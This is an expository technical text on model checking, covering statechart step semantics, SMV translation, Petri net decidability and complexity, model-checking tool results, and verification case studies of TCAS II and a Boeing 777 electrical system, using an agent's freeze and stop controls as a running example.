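STATEMATE is a set of graphical tools for specifying and analysing systems such as embedded controllers, which Harel, Lachover and colleagues described in *STATEMATE* (1990). Its rules for a step come from Harel and Naamad's *The STATEMATE Semantics of Statecharts* (1996). Bhaduri and Ramesh (2008), in *Model Checking of Statechart Models Survey and Research Directions*, summarise them in four points:

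- A change made in one step becomes visible only in the next.
- An event lasts for one step.
- All calculations use the situation at the start of the step.
- The system always takes a maximal set of transitions that do not conflict.

Kästner's lecture slides *Embedded Systems 2002/2003* give the same rules, and identify the first as the main point of dispute between the various proposals.

By contrast, a UML state machine processes one event at a time and reaches a stable configuration before taking up the next, as André and colleagues explain from version 2.5.1 of the specification. During each of these run-to-completion steps, one event can still trigger transitions in several regions.

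| Rule | What happens from (Approved, Open) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UML, *execute* first | *execute* leads to (Running, Open), then *freeze* changes both regions | (Idle, Frozen) |
| UML, *freeze* first | *freeze* leads to (Approved, Frozen), then the guard blocks *execute* | (Approved, Frozen) |
| STATEMATE, same step | both events trigger a transition, one in each region | (Running, Frozen) |

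In STATEMATE, the guard on *execute* is true because Status is still Open at the start of the step. The arrow that would abort a running call does not apply, because Work is still in Approved. *Execute* and the *freeze* arrow in Status do not conflict, so the system must take both. The *freeze* event is gone by the next step, so the call continues in a frozen system until it finishes or someone sends *freeze* again.

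Under UML's rule, the requirement holds in every run because it is an inductive invariant. Only *execute* leads into Running, and it requires Open and does not change Status. Only *freeze* leads into Frozen, and the same event ends any running call. The agent can reach the seven configurations other than Running with Frozen. It reaches the four with Open by proposing, approving and executing, and the three with Frozen by a *freeze* in Idle, Proposed or Approved. Under STATEMATE's rule, it can reach all eight, so the requirement fails.

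UML's rule protects the agent only if the tool call is not part of a run-to-completion step. André and colleagues note that a machine cannot process an event while an entry behaviour is under way. If a programmer writes the tool call as the entry behaviour of Running, a *freeze* that arrives during the call has to wait until the call returns. The model still never enters the forbidden configuration, but *freeze* cannot abort the call. UML also has do-behaviours, which start after the entry behaviour and end when the system leaves the state, so a call that someone may need to interrupt should be written as a do-behaviour. Harel makes the same distinction between actions, which ideally take no time, and activities, which always take some.

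The simplest repair under STATEMATE's rule is to strengthen the guard to *execute [in Open and not freeze]*. If both events arrive together, the agent then goes to (Approved, Frozen). The requirement is inductive again, because any step that enters Running leaves Status in Open.

Another possible repair is to let the Monitor region generate *freeze*. Under the RSML rules, this works if *freeze* has no other source, because outside events such as *execute* occur only in the first microstep and *freeze* only in later ones. If *execute* and *alert* arrive together, *execute* starts the call in the first microstep, and *freeze* aborts it and freezes the system in the second. The repair also works in STATEMATE's asynchronous model of time, where a chain of steps runs to its end before the tool reads new outside events. It can fail in STATEMATE's synchronous model, where the system takes a single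 step at each clock tick. An alert at one tick generates a *freeze* that takes effect at the next, and if *execute* arrives in between, the two events coincide again.

### When an inner and an outer arrow compete

An event can trigger both an arrow on an outer state and an arrow on a state inside it. STATEMATE gives priority to the outer arrow and UML to the inner one. Jaroslav Gergic of IBM reported the discrepancy to the Object Management Group, which maintains UML (Gergic, 2005, in *UML 2.2 RTF Avatar*). His example is a device with a *power_off* arrow on its outer state ON. Under UML's rule, if someone adds a *power_off* arrow from a state inside ON back to itself, the device then ignores the signal. The danger is greater if the inner states are in a separate diagram, because a reader of the main diagram sees only the outer arrow. The group resolved the issue by adding a clarification,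 and UML 2.5.1 still gives priority to the inner arrow.

The release agent's *stop* arrow has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer adds an arrow labelled *stop / log* from Running back to Running so that the agent logs every stop request. In STATEMATE the agent stops without logging the request, whereas in UML it logs the request and keeps running. RSML, as Chan and colleagues define it, gives neither arrow priority, so either can be taken and a model checker has to explore both. The property "whenever *stop* occurs in Active, the next configuration contains Stopped" therefore holds for this chart only under STATEMATE's rule.

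Nesting can also replace the guard in the two-region example. If Frozen is placed beside Active, as Stopped is, instead of in a parallel region, no configuration contains both Running and Frozen, so the diagram's structure guarantees the requirement. But this does not guarantee that a freeze takes effect. When *execute* and *freeze* arrive together, the two arrows now conflict. Under STATEMATE's rules, the outer arrow takes priority and the agent freezes. Under the RSML rules, the system may take *execute* instead, and the *freeze* event is lost at the end of the microstep. The forbidden configuration is still unreachable, but the agent is running a call after someone has told it to freeze. The designers need a second property requiring every *freeze* to lead to Frozen.

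### Translation into a model checker's input

Most approaches to checking a statechart translate it into the input language of an existing model checker. Chan and colleagues used SMV, whose programs consist of variables, rules for their next values, and properties. Their method gives each or-state one variable, whose possible values are the states inside it. Each event becomes a Boolean, which is true when the event is present, and each guard becomes a condition on the variables. For the two-region agent, the core of the program is:

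```
VAR
  Work    : {Idle, Proposed, Approved, Running};
  Status  : {Open, Frozen};
  execute : boolean;
  freeze  : boolean;
  -- and a Boolean for each of the other five events
DEFINE
  t_execute := Work = Approved & execute & Status = Open;
  t_abort   := Work = Running & freeze;
  t_freeze  := Status = Open & freeze;
  -- and a definition for each of the other five arrows
ASSIGN
  init(Work)   := Idle;
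  init(Status) := Open;
  next(Work) := case
    t_execute            : Running;
    t_abort | t_finish   : Idle;
    t_approve & t_reject : {Idle, Approved};
    t_approve            : Approved;
    t_reject             : Idle;
    t_propose            : Proposed;
    1                    : Work;
  esac;
  next(Status) := case
    t_freeze : Frozen;
    t_thaw   : Open;
    1        : Status;
  esac;
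SPEC AG !(Work = Running & Status = Frozen)
```

In each `case`, SMV uses the first line whose condition is true, and the final line, marked 1, leaves the variable unchanged. SMV computes the next values of Work and Status from their current values and updates both at the same time, so it evaluates every guard at the start of the step, as STATEMATE does. The program does not restrict when events occur, so the checker considers all $2^7 = 128$ combinations of the seven events at every step. It finds a three-step counterexample: *propose*, then *approve*, then *execute* and *freeze* together.

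To check the chart under UML's rule, we can replace the seven Booleans with a single variable whose value is one event or none. Each step then has eight possibilities instead of 128, and the property holds. Whether the agent counts as safe therefore depends on a small change to the program that doesn't appear in the diagram.

The variables for Work and Status have eight combinations of values, one for each configuration. Using a Boolean for each of the six states would have given 64 combinations, most of them meaningless. No arrow in this chart generates an event, so every step takes one microstep. For charts whose steps can take several microsteps, Chan and colleagues define a symbol `stable`, which is true when no event is present. Inputs can change and outside events can occur only when `stable` is true, which enforces the synchrony hypothesis.

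Timing conditions need counters. If an approval expires after ten minutes, the model must count the minutes since the human gave it. A counter from 0 to 10 is enough because all larger values have the same effect, so the model stays finite. History also needs memory. According to Bhaduri and Ramesh, a plain H requires a variable for the last inner state, and H* requires storing the configuration at every level below.

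Conflicts are easy to translate wrongly. If *approve* and *reject* arrive together in Proposed, the chart allows either result, so the program above includes a line that gives a set of two values, and the checker explores both. Without that line, SMV would use the first line that applies, and the checker would never examine the rejection in this case. Chan and colleagues also describe a more general translation that uses the change of state to determine which arrows the system has taken. They warn that it fails if two conflicting arrows have the same source, target and actions, as *finish* and *freeze* do in Running. If both events occurred, the translated model would deadlock, although the chart would not.

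Engineers still do such translations by hand. Melinte (2025), in *UML Statecharts Formal Verification*, found little guidance on how to write a UML statechart in Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. He worked out two methods, using a lamp with two switches as the example. The first writes the chart as a flat state machine in a single process, and the resulting lamp model had fewer than 300 states. The second uses one process for each state of the chart, which is easier to keep faithful to a large diagram, but the model had just under 4,000 states.

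Melinte also warns that implementations differ in the order they run actions. When a system changes state in UML, it runs the old state's exit actions, then the action on the arrow, then the new state's entry actions. Some implementations run the arrow's action first. If leaving Approved deletes the approval record, and the action on the *execute* arrow checks for that record before sending the call, the call always fails in UML's order but goes through in the other.

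### What formal versions of UML leave out

The UML specification describes state machines in natural language, so anyone who wants to check one must first define its meaning mathematically. André and colleagues surveyed 61 attempts to do this from 1997 to 2021. Of these, 45 translate state machines into an existing formal language, such as Promela, Petri nets, or the input language of SMV. The other 16 define the possible steps directly with mathematical rules. Translation lets people use mature model checkers, but it can add intermediate states that slow the search, and counterexamples are often hard to relate to the original diagram. Direct definitions avoid these problems, but most come with no tool.

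Neither family covers the whole language. The survey gives each feature a score, counting partial support as half and unclear cases as a quarter:

| Feature | Translations | Direct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel regions | 68% | 68% |
| Run-to-completion step | 29% | 60% |
| Deferred events (kept for a later state) | 21% | 43% |
| Deep history (H*) | 17% | 43% |
| Time | 13% | 26% |
| Submachines (a whole chart used as a state) | 10% | 32% |
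| Entry and exit points of a composite state | 2% | 25% |

The low score for the run-to-completion step matters most for safety because this rule keeps *execute* and *freeze* apart. A translation that handles it differently can give the wrong verdict on the two-region agent. The survey mentions a 2010 study by Hansen and colleagues that compared several definitions of the step and found that the choice affected which properties held. Part of the difficulty is that the specification itself is unclear. Fecher, Schönborn and colleagues listed 29 unclear points in UML 2.0 state machines, and a later paper added another.

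Only one of the eleven Petri net translations in the survey reproduces the run-to-completion step, even though statecharts and Petri nets are both graphical and deal with concurrency. Whether a Petri net transition can fire depends only on the tokens in its input places, whereas a UML transition can be blocked by a higher-priority one elsewhere in the chart. André and colleagues think a net can encode this priority, but usually only in a cumbersome way.

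The survey examined eleven tools for verifying UML state machines and found that only four were still available in 2022. One of the unavailable tools, USMMC, implemented the most complete definition in the survey, which covers every listed feature except time. Its developer wrote it as a doctoral student. After she graduated, her university deleted her data, and she eventually lost her own backups. An engineer who wants to repeat a published check may therefore have to write the translator again.

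### Newer languages and smaller subsets

Recent tools often make the problem manageable by leaving out the difficult constructs. SCXML is a text format for statecharts, and its specification describes their meaning only informally. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (2026) accepts SCXML models but excludes nested states, parallel states and history, on the grounds that a precise semantics for nested and parallel states is difficult to define. Without nested states, a designer using SCAN has to rewrite the single *stop* arrow as one arrow for each state. SCAN also excludes the command that cancels a delayed event, because SCXML does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

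Concurrency can then come from separate machines. *AS2FM* (2025) models a robot's software as a set of SCXML machines that exchange events, and translates the set into JANI, a common input format for model checkers. Modeled this way, the release agent would be two machines, one for Work and one for Status, that share their states by exchanging events. The guard *in Open* would test the Work machine's own copy of the status, which could be out of date when *execute* arrives, so the designer would have to check the race between *execute* and *freeze* again.

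RoboChart, a language for robot software, keeps a hierarchical structure and gives a subset of UML state machines a formal semantics. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), its tool calculates a model's semantics in the process language CSP, calls the model checker FDR and produces a report. It can also translate models for PRISM, a checker for probabilistic systems. The user does not need to write a translation or choose a rule for steps.

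SysML, a relative of UML for engineering whole systems, is moving in the same direction. *Automating Physics-Based Reasoning for SysML Model Validation* (2025) describes a plug-in by Mahani and colleagues that translates SysML state machines into the input of NuSMV, a successor of SMV, and replays the results in the modelling tool, so the engineer does not have to interpret the checker's output. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) explains that the second version of SysML builds on KerML, a formal kernel that gives structure and behaviour a common semantic basis, instead of extending UML as the first version did. This gives translation tools a more precise starting point, though each must still reproduce the semantics correctly.

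Language models can now write statecharts. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) uses the model checker UPPAAL to check that a generated chart cannot get stuck and that every state is reachable. These basic checks can find a missing or misdirected arrow. The two-region agent passes both under STATEMATE's rule, because some event can always move it on and it can reach all six states, but it can still run a tool call while frozen. To find that fault, someone has to state the safety property and choose the right rule for simultaneous events.

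## Which properties can be decided, and at what cost?

A question about nets is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every net in finite time. If a loop has finitely many states, exhaustive search is such an algorithm, limited only by the time and memory it needs. If tokens can accumulate without limit, it is not obvious that any algorithm works. For ordinary Petri nets, such an algorithm usually exists, but similar-sounding questions can require vastly different amounts of time and memory.

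### Five questions about a loop

| Question | What it asks of the net | Example in a control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Can it reach exactly the marking $M$? | Can the agent finish with one release live and no open call, unspent approval or held lock? |
| Coverability | Can it reach a marking with at least as many tokens as $M$ in every place? | Can two agents ever hold the lock? |
| Boundedness | Is there a limit that no place ever exceeds? | Can unspent approvals pile up for ever? |
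| Deadlock | Can it reach a marking at which no transition is enabled? | Can the loop get stuck? |
| Liveness | From every reachable marking, can every transition become enabled again? | Is a restart always still possible? |

The term "live" is confusing because a live net keeps every event possible, whereas a liveness property requires an event to happen. The six-place release agent is not live, because *execute* can never fire again after three calls.

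A net is unbounded exactly when some run passes through one marking and later reaches another with at least as many tokens in every place and more in at least one. The net can repeat the transitions between the two markings forever, adding tokens to that place each time. The release agent with the *timeout* transition is unbounded because *propose*, *approve*, *execute* and *timeout* restore the token in idle and all three units of budget but leave an extra token in spent.

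### Why most safety invariants are coverability questions

Safety requirements usually forbid having too much of something, such as two agents editing one file or a fourth call when the limit is three. If such a requirement forbids a marking, it also forbids every larger one, because adding tokens doesn't remove the violation. Checking whether the loop can reach a forbidden marking is therefore a coverability problem. Checking whether a forbidden transition can ever fire is also a coverability problem, because a transition is enabled exactly when its input places hold at least the tokens it needs.

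Coverability cannot express a condition that requires a place to be empty, such as "a call is running and no approval is on record". The designer can add a place that holds a token whenever there is no approval. The forbidden marking then has a token in running and a token in the new place, which coverability can express.

Coverability is easier because a few smallest markings describe the whole forbidden set, even if the set is infinite. An algorithm can start from these and work backwards. Take the file-locking net again, in which *begin* moves an agent from waiting to editing and takes the lock, and *end* returns it. To find out whether two agents can edit at once, the algorithm collects the smallest markings from which this could happen:

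- two tokens in editing;
- one token each in waiting, lock and editing, since *begin* then puts a second token into editing;
- two tokens each in waiting and lock, since *begin* can then fire twice.

Going back another step yields only markings at least as large as one of these three, so the search stops. If the loop starts with one token in lock and none in editing, its initial marking is not at least as large as any of them, so the three markings settle the question for any number of waiting agents. The search always ends because, by Dickson's lemma, every infinite sequence of markings contains one that is at least as large as an earlier one.

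It can take a very long time, though. Lipton showed in 1976 that in some nets, the shortest run that covers a given marking has a length doubly exponential in the size of the net. Rackoff proved in 1978 that exponential memory is always enough. Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Coverability in VASS Revisited*, closed a gap that remained between the two results. They describe a system as a finite set of modes plus $d$ counters without a limit. If $n$ is the size of the description, including the numbers in it, and the system can cover the target at all, some run of length at most

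$$n^{2^{O(d)}}$$

does so. Coverability is complete for exponential space, which means that exponential memory is enough and that no algorithm can manage with substantially less on every net. Boundedness has the same cost.

In the formula, the loop's modes count towards $n$, and only the unlimited quantities count towards $d$. For a fixed $d$, the bound is polynomial in $n$. A loop with hundreds of modes and one unlimited pool of approvals is therefore a far easier case than one with ten unlimited pools.

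### The price of an exact answer

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a net can reach an exact marking, with no extra tokens left over. Künnemann and colleagues describe this as allowing one test for zero on each counter. Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable, and many researchers came to believe that it, too, needed only exponential space. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (Czerwiński, Lasota and colleagues, 2018) refuted this. *The Reachability Problem in Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (Leroux, 2021) and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2022) then independently established that the problem is Ackermann-complete.

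Reachability is Ackermann-complete, which means that a known algorithm needs time that grows roughly like the Ackermann function, and no algorithm can do essentially better on every net. To define this function, let $F_1(n) = 2n$, and let $F_k(n)$ be the result of applying $F_{k-1}$ $n$ times, starting from 1. Then $F_2(n) = 2^n$, and $F_3(n)$ is a tower of $n$ twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function is $F_n(n)$. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos. Leroux shows that ten counters are already enough for the time needed to outgrow every tower of fixed height.

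The Ackermann result describes the worst case, and real nets are often much easier to check. *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (2026), for instance, cites the result but still builds its verifier on SMPT, a reachability checker for Petri nets.

Deciding deadlock is at least as hard as deciding reachability. In *Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets*, Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg (1995) show how to reduce reachability to deadlock. They add a transition that can halt the original net at any moment, and others that then remove exactly the tokens of the target marking. If a token is missing or left over, some transition can keep firing forever, so the new net deadlocks only if the original reached exactly the target marking. They also reduce deadlock to liveness, and an older result by Hack reduces liveness to reachability. For a loop with unlimited quantities, checking whether it can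 get stuck can therefore take far more computation than checking whether two agents can hold the lock at the same time.

If a net can test for zero in the middle of a run, no algorithm can decide reachability in every case. Leroux notes that two counters are enough to make it undecidable. Coverability becomes undecidable as well, so even an ordinary safety check has no general method. A rule such as "deploy only when the queue of bug reports is empty" has this effect if the queue has no maximum length. If the maximum is known, a second place can replace the test, as spent does for budget.

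### When every quantity has a limit

Most control loops are bounded, or can easily be made so. Cheng and colleagues prove that reachability, deadlock and liveness are all PSPACE-complete if no place ever holds more than one token. An algorithm can then decide them with polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time.

A net with 100 such places has up to $2^{100}$ markings, about $10^{30}$, but an algorithm that may guess which transition fires next needs only about 200 bits to decide reachability. It uses 100 bits for the current marking and 100 to count firings, and it can stop after $2^{100}$ firings because a longer run must revisit a marking. Replacing the guesses with a systematic search roughly squares the memory. Esparza's *Decidability and complexity of Petri net problems* extends the polynomial memory bound to nearly every question in the literature, including all properties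 in CTL, the logic of "AG" and "EF", and in LTL, a logic that describes single runs. The bound also holds for nets with a higher limit per place, if that limit is known in advance.

Some properties are easier still to decide in free-choice nets, where transitions that compete for a token need exactly the same inputs. For one-token free-choice nets, Cheng and colleagues list liveness as solvable in polynomial time, although deadlock is still NP-complete. The release agent is free-choice, because only *approve* and *reject* compete and both need just the token in proposed. If the designers add an incident that can take the token out of approved, it competes with *execute*, which also needs a unit of budget, so the net is no longer free-choice. Emergency stops tend to create this kind of competition, so the loops with the most safety features are often not free-choice.

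A statechart with finitely many states and variable values has finitely many configurations, so every question in this section is decidable for it. Esparza's polynomial memory bound also holds for parallel regions, because they are finite state machines that communicate by finite means. The difficulty is that each added region multiplies the number of configurations. If ten release agents each have a four-state Work region and share a two-state Status region, the chart has $4^{10} \times 2 = 2{,}097{,}152$ configurations. With twenty agents, it has 2.2 trillion.

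A Petri net can represent the same agents as identical tokens in four places. It then has 572 markings for ten agents and 3,542 for twenty, because each marking records only how many agents are at each stage, not which ones. This advantage shrinks or disappears when a requirement distinguishes between agents, because their tokens then need colours.

### How tools avoid listing every state

Engineers call this growth state explosion. Current checkers combine several methods against it.

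A decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph. Each node stands for one variable and has an arrow for each of its values, and identical parts appear only once. For ten independent components with three states each, the diagram of all 59,049 combinations has ten nodes besides its end point, because the state of one component does not restrict the others. The order of the variables can greatly affect the diagram's size. Amat, Amparore and colleagues report in *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest* that tedd, a tool that relies on decision diagrams, also runs an ordinary search in case it finds no good order.

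Partial-order reduction skips equivalent orderings. If ten independent tests can start in any order, a plain search visits $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of started and unstarted tests. Fixing one order leaves eleven. The reduction is valid only if the tests do not affect each other and the property being checked does not depend on the skipped combinations. A property such as "no more than five tests run while the scan is pending" may depend on them.

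A structural reduction simplifies the net before the search begins. In the release agent, only *execute* puts a token into running and only *finish* takes it out. If the property does not mention running, the checker can merge the two transitions and delete the place. This reduces the number of reachable markings from 15 to 12 and preserves the dead one.

If the state equation has no solution for a forbidden marking, such as one with a fourth token in the release agent's spent place, that marking is unreachable and the checker does not need to search. If there is a solution, the marking may or may not be reachable. According to Amat and colleagues, SMPT can then add more constraints, such as place invariants and traps (sets of places that never become empty once they hold a token), and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions.

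Amat and colleagues also measured how much such preparation helps. In 2023 an older tool, Marcie, answered 624 questions about deadlock, liveness and similar properties on its own. Adding a first pass that used structural reductions, an SMT solver and random walks through the net raised the total to 7,767.

### The 2026 Model Checking Contest

The Model Checking Contest compares Petri net tools every year on a common set of nets. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) lists six tools that qualified: ITS-Tools, TAPAAL, SMPT, tedd and two newcomers, TY and petrivet. The organisers used 1,953 nets built from 147 models, some with more than 100,000 places. Each run had 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes.

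For each category, the table shows the tool that gave the most correct answers and the share of questions it answered.

| Category | What the tools had to determine | Most answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space | the number of markings and firings, and the largest numbers of tokens | tedd | 70% |
| Global properties | deadlock, liveness and three others | ITS-Tools | 94% |
| Upper bounds | the most tokens that a set of places can hold | ITS-Tools | 96% |
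| Reachability | whether a condition holds in some, or in every, reachable marking | TAPAAL | 96% |
| CTL | properties of branching runs | TAPAAL | 74% |
| LTL | properties of single runs | TAPAAL | 93% |

Safety invariants belong to the reachability category, where the best tool answered 96% of the questions. The best tool for counting markings answered 70%. A checker can often prove that a marking is unreachable even in a net whose markings it could not count.

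Across all categories, TAPAAL answered 200,985 of about 236,300 questions (85%), even though it did not enter the state-space category. Kordon and colleagues report that all the tools together computed 79%, but that figure seems to leave out answers that only one tool gave.

These results probably overstate how well the tools prove safety. The organisers generate the formulas at random, because few models come with their own requirements. Amat and colleagues found that a single example was enough to settle 74% of the 2023 reachability questions about which transitions can fire. Finding an example is usually easier than proving that none exists.

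Wrong answers were rare. Among the answers the organisers could compare, ITS-Tools gave 3 wrong ones out of 183,862, and TAPAAL, SMPT and tedd gave none. TY, whose developer used generative AI, gave 147 out of 45,041, and petrivet gave 46 out of 1,867. According to the results page of the Model Checking Contest (2025), an answer counts as correct if at least three tools agree on it. Agreement is good evidence, but tools that share an error would also agree. For a requirement that matters, an engineer can use SMPT to produce a certificate of the invariant and check it with another program.

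### Adding time, probability and continuous change

Suppose the harness sends a deployment call to a server and waits for a reply. Replies can get lost, so if none arrives within 30 seconds, the harness sends the call again. The server kills any call that has run for 20 seconds. Two copies of the call must never run at the same time.

The net needs three transitions if we ignore replies that arrive. *Send* takes a token from ready and puts one into waiting and one into running. *Stop* removes a token from running when the call ends or the server kills it. *Timeout* moves the token from waiting back to ready. A checker that ignores time reports the run *send*, *timeout*, *send*, which puts two tokens into running. The alarm is false because the first call is over at least ten seconds before the timeout.

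A time Petri net gives each transition an interval $[a, b]$. The transition cannot fire until it has been enabled for $a$ seconds, and it must fire by the time $b$ seconds have passed unless another firing disables it. With $[0, 20]$ for *stop* and $[30, 30]$ for *timeout*, the model no longer allows two copies of a call to run together. This proof relies on the server killing a call within 20 seconds. If an overloaded server takes 35 seconds, two copies can run together, as in the untimed model.

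Deadlines also make it possible to test for zero. Let the transition *nonempty* need a control token and a token from a queue, with the interval $[0, 0]$, and let *empty* need only the control token, with the interval $[1, 1]$. If the queue has a token, *nonempty* must fire at once, which removes the control token, so *empty* can fire only when the queue is empty. Reachability and coverability are therefore undecidable for time Petri nets in general. They are decidable if every place has a limit on its number of tokens and the intervals have rational end points, because a tool can then group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many classes.

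A stochastic Petri net is used to calculate how likely an event is or how long it takes on average. In the basic version, every transition has a random, exponentially distributed delay. Any enabled transition can then fire first, so the reachable markings are the same as in the untimed net. Deciding reachability therefore takes as much computation as before, and the false alarm remains, but its probability can now be calculated. If a call lasts 5 seconds on average and the timeout takes 30 on average, the timeout comes first in one case out of seven. An exponential delay is a poor model of a fixed timeout. If the timeout came after exactly 30 seconds and the server killed no calls, only $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of them would still be running.

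Richer stochastic nets also have transitions that fire immediately and take priority over those with a delay. In an unbounded net, these transitions again make it possible to test for zero, which leads to undecidability. Calculating exact probabilities usually means solving equations with one unknown for each marking, so state explosion is a problem here too. For unbounded nets, engineers mostly rely on approximation or simulation.

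Hybrid models add quantities that change continuously, such as the distance between two aircraft. Each mode has an equation that describes how they change. For example, the distance falls at 900 knots until a pilot turns, and then at another rate. Reachability is undecidable in general, even if every rate is constant within a mode. Many tools therefore use bounded model checking, which examines only runs with a limited number of mode changes. It can find a collision, but if it finds none, one may still occur in a run with more mode changes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on eleven benchmark problems with constant rates.

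### Why liveness needs fairness

Suppose two agents share the file lock, and each goes back to waiting after editing the file. The designers want every waiting agent to get the lock eventually, but a checker will report that this property fails. In one counterexample, both agents wait forever while the lock is free, because an enabled transition does not have to fire. In another, one agent takes the lock again each time it becomes free, so the other never gets it.

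Fairness assumptions exclude such runs. Under weak fairness, a transition that stays enabled from some point on must eventually fire. This rules out the run in which nothing happens, but it still allows one agent to monopolise the lock, because the other agent's *begin* is disabled whenever the lock is taken. Under strong fairness, a transition that becomes enabled infinitely often must fire infinitely often, so both agents get their turn.

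An engineer can write the fairness assumption into the property itself, for example "if the run is fair, then every waiting agent eventually edits the file". Esparza notes that LTL or CTL can express both kinds of fairness. The check therefore still needs only polynomial memory for nets with a known limit on the tokens in each place.

Safety properties need no fairness assumption, because a run that has already violated one can still continue fairly.

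Each fairness assumption needs a justification in the real system. A lock that serves requests in order of arrival justifies strong fairness for *begin*. For the release agent, strong fairness for *approve* would mean that a reviewer who keeps receiving proposals must eventually approve one. A proof that every agent eventually deploys would then depend on a promise that a careful reviewer should not make. A safer assumption is that the reviewer eventually approves or rejects each proposal. This is enough to prove that no proposal waits for ever, but not that the agent ever deploys.

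## What has checking found in aircraft and robots?

Researchers have used model checking on specifications and models of real controllers, including a collision-avoidance system, an aircraft's electrical supply, a wheeled robot and several drones. The checks found contradictions, logical flaws and missed deadlines, some of them in a model that engineers had already simulated extensively. The checks also produced false alarms when the model of the controller's surroundings was too crude. None of the studies tracked a system after it entered service, so they do not show how many failures checking has prevented.

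### The TCAS II specification

The requirements for TCAS II, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, fill about 400 pages of RSML. About 30% of them describe Own-Aircraft, the part that decides what the pilot sees. Most of the rest describes Other-Aircraft, which tracks up to 30 nearby aircraft and can propose a manoeuvre for each. Chan and colleagues translated Own-Aircraft from a preliminary version of the requirements into SMV's input language and added a rough model of one other aircraft.

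The result had 227 Boolean variables, 134 of them for altitudes and vertical speeds. It had about $1.4 \times 10^{65}$ states, of which at least $9.6 \times 10^{56}$ were reachable. Each check took less than seven minutes on a workstation with 128 MB of memory.

| Property | Verdict | Time | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions are never enabled together | false | 387 s | known inconsistencies in an early version |
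| The eight cases that define the target vertical speed never overlap | false | 290 s | false alarm |
| Every step ends | true | 58 s | |
| No Descend advisory below 1,000 feet | true | 167 s | |
| No Increase-Descend advisory below 1,450 feet | false | 194 s | wrong comparison sign |
| The target vertical speed agrees with a Climb advisory | false | 326 s | previously unknown contradiction |

The conflicting transitions involved the sensitivity level, which determines how much airspace TCAS II protects around the aircraft. In the early version, the same conditions allowed the system to either raise or lower the level. Heimdahl and Leveson had already found these conflicts by a different method, and Chan and colleagues tested whether a model checker would find them too. It did, and it confirmed that a later draft, which the team used for the other checks, no longer contained them.

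An Increase-Descend advisory tells the pilot to descend faster, which is dangerous near the ground. According to a TCAS II document, the system never issues one below 1,450 feet, but the checker found a run in which it does. One guard in the specification contained ">" instead of "≤", so the ban lasted for only one step. The team had already noticed the wrong sign while translating the specification, and the counterexample showed what the error could lead to.

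The contradiction in the last row was new to the team. Besides the advisory, the pilot sees a target vertical speed, which should be at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards when the advisory is Climb. The checker found a run of three steps in which the two disagree:

1. Another aircraft approaches and TCAS II advises the pilot to descend, with a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute downwards.
2. The descent turns out to be too slow. The advisory becomes Increase-Descend and the target becomes 2,500 feet per minute downwards.
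3. The situation changes and TCAS II reverses its advisory to Climb, but the target is still at least 1,500 feet per minute downwards.

A pilot in this situation would see an instruction to climb next to a target for descending. Chan and colleagues had no access to later versions of the specification, so they did not know whether the contradiction remained.

### The model of the other aircraft

The overlap between the eight cases was a false alarm. In the counterexample, Other-Aircraft switched from Increase-Climb to Increase-Descend in a single step, which the full specification forbids. The rough model allowed this because it let Other-Aircraft move almost freely between its states. When the team ruled out such jumps, the property held. Checking that the target never falls when a new Increase-Climb advisory appears produced a second false alarm of the same kind.

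A model that allows more behaviour than the real system can still be used to prove safety. If the rough Other-Aircraft can do everything the real one can, and no run of the model reaches a forbidden state, then no run of the real specification does either. But a reported violation may depend on behaviour that the real component never shows, so an engineer has to examine each counterexample. The reasoning also fails for properties such as "AG EF restart", which require that something remains possible, because the model might restart only through a transition that the real system lacks.

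Every restriction that removes a false alarm adds an assumption to the proof. To check the two bans on descending near the ground, the team also had to constrain Other-Aircraft, which contains part of the logic for those bans. The result that TCAS II issues no Descend advisory below 1,000 feet therefore holds only if the remaining 70% of the requirements satisfies those constraints. Chan and colleagues consider the restrictions useful because each one records a previously unwritten dependence between two parts of the specification. They suggest checking the first part while engineers are still designing the second, then using the assumptions as requirements for the second part.

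The model left out the pilot's reactions and the movement of the aircraft, so checking it could show that an advisory was consistent, but not that two aircraft would stay apart if both pilots obeyed.

### The electrical system of the Boeing 777

An airliner's electrical system distributes power from generators to buses, the lines that supply everything else on board. If the left generator fails, circuit breakers reconnect the left main bus to the right generator. In *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (2001) checked a statechart of the Boeing 777's main and backup alternating-current supply. The statechart had 101 Boolean variables and about $10^{27}$ states. Boeing had built it for research, so its errors were not necessarily errors in the aircraft. Simulation had made the team reasonably confident that the statechart was correct.

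The checker confirmed that every bus has power when no component has failed. It also found that a power source can supply more than one bus in this situation, which the requirements forbid. In the counterexample, a failed breaker leaves the right generator supplying both main buses. The breaker then recovers but stays in its old position, because it moves only in response to an event and its recovery does not generate one. The team changed the model so that a recovered breaker moves to the position its controller indicates, and the model then met the requirement.

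The main buses are also supposed to survive any single failure, but the checker found that when one breaker failed, another did not respond, so both buses lost power. The team did not try to fix this flaw.

One counterexample exposed a mistake in the property. The team had expected both backup buses to survive two failures, but the requirements call for only one to survive. After they corrected the property, the checker refuted it again because of another logical flaw. In the second counterexample, two power sources fail and recover, and then two breakers fail at the same time.

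Simulation could have found these flaws only if someone had thought to include components that fail, recover and fail again. Every breaker in the model had the mistake about recovery. The team checked the model several years after Boeing had built it, and concluded that checking a small part early would have caught the mistake before anyone copied it.

### Making the checks fast enough

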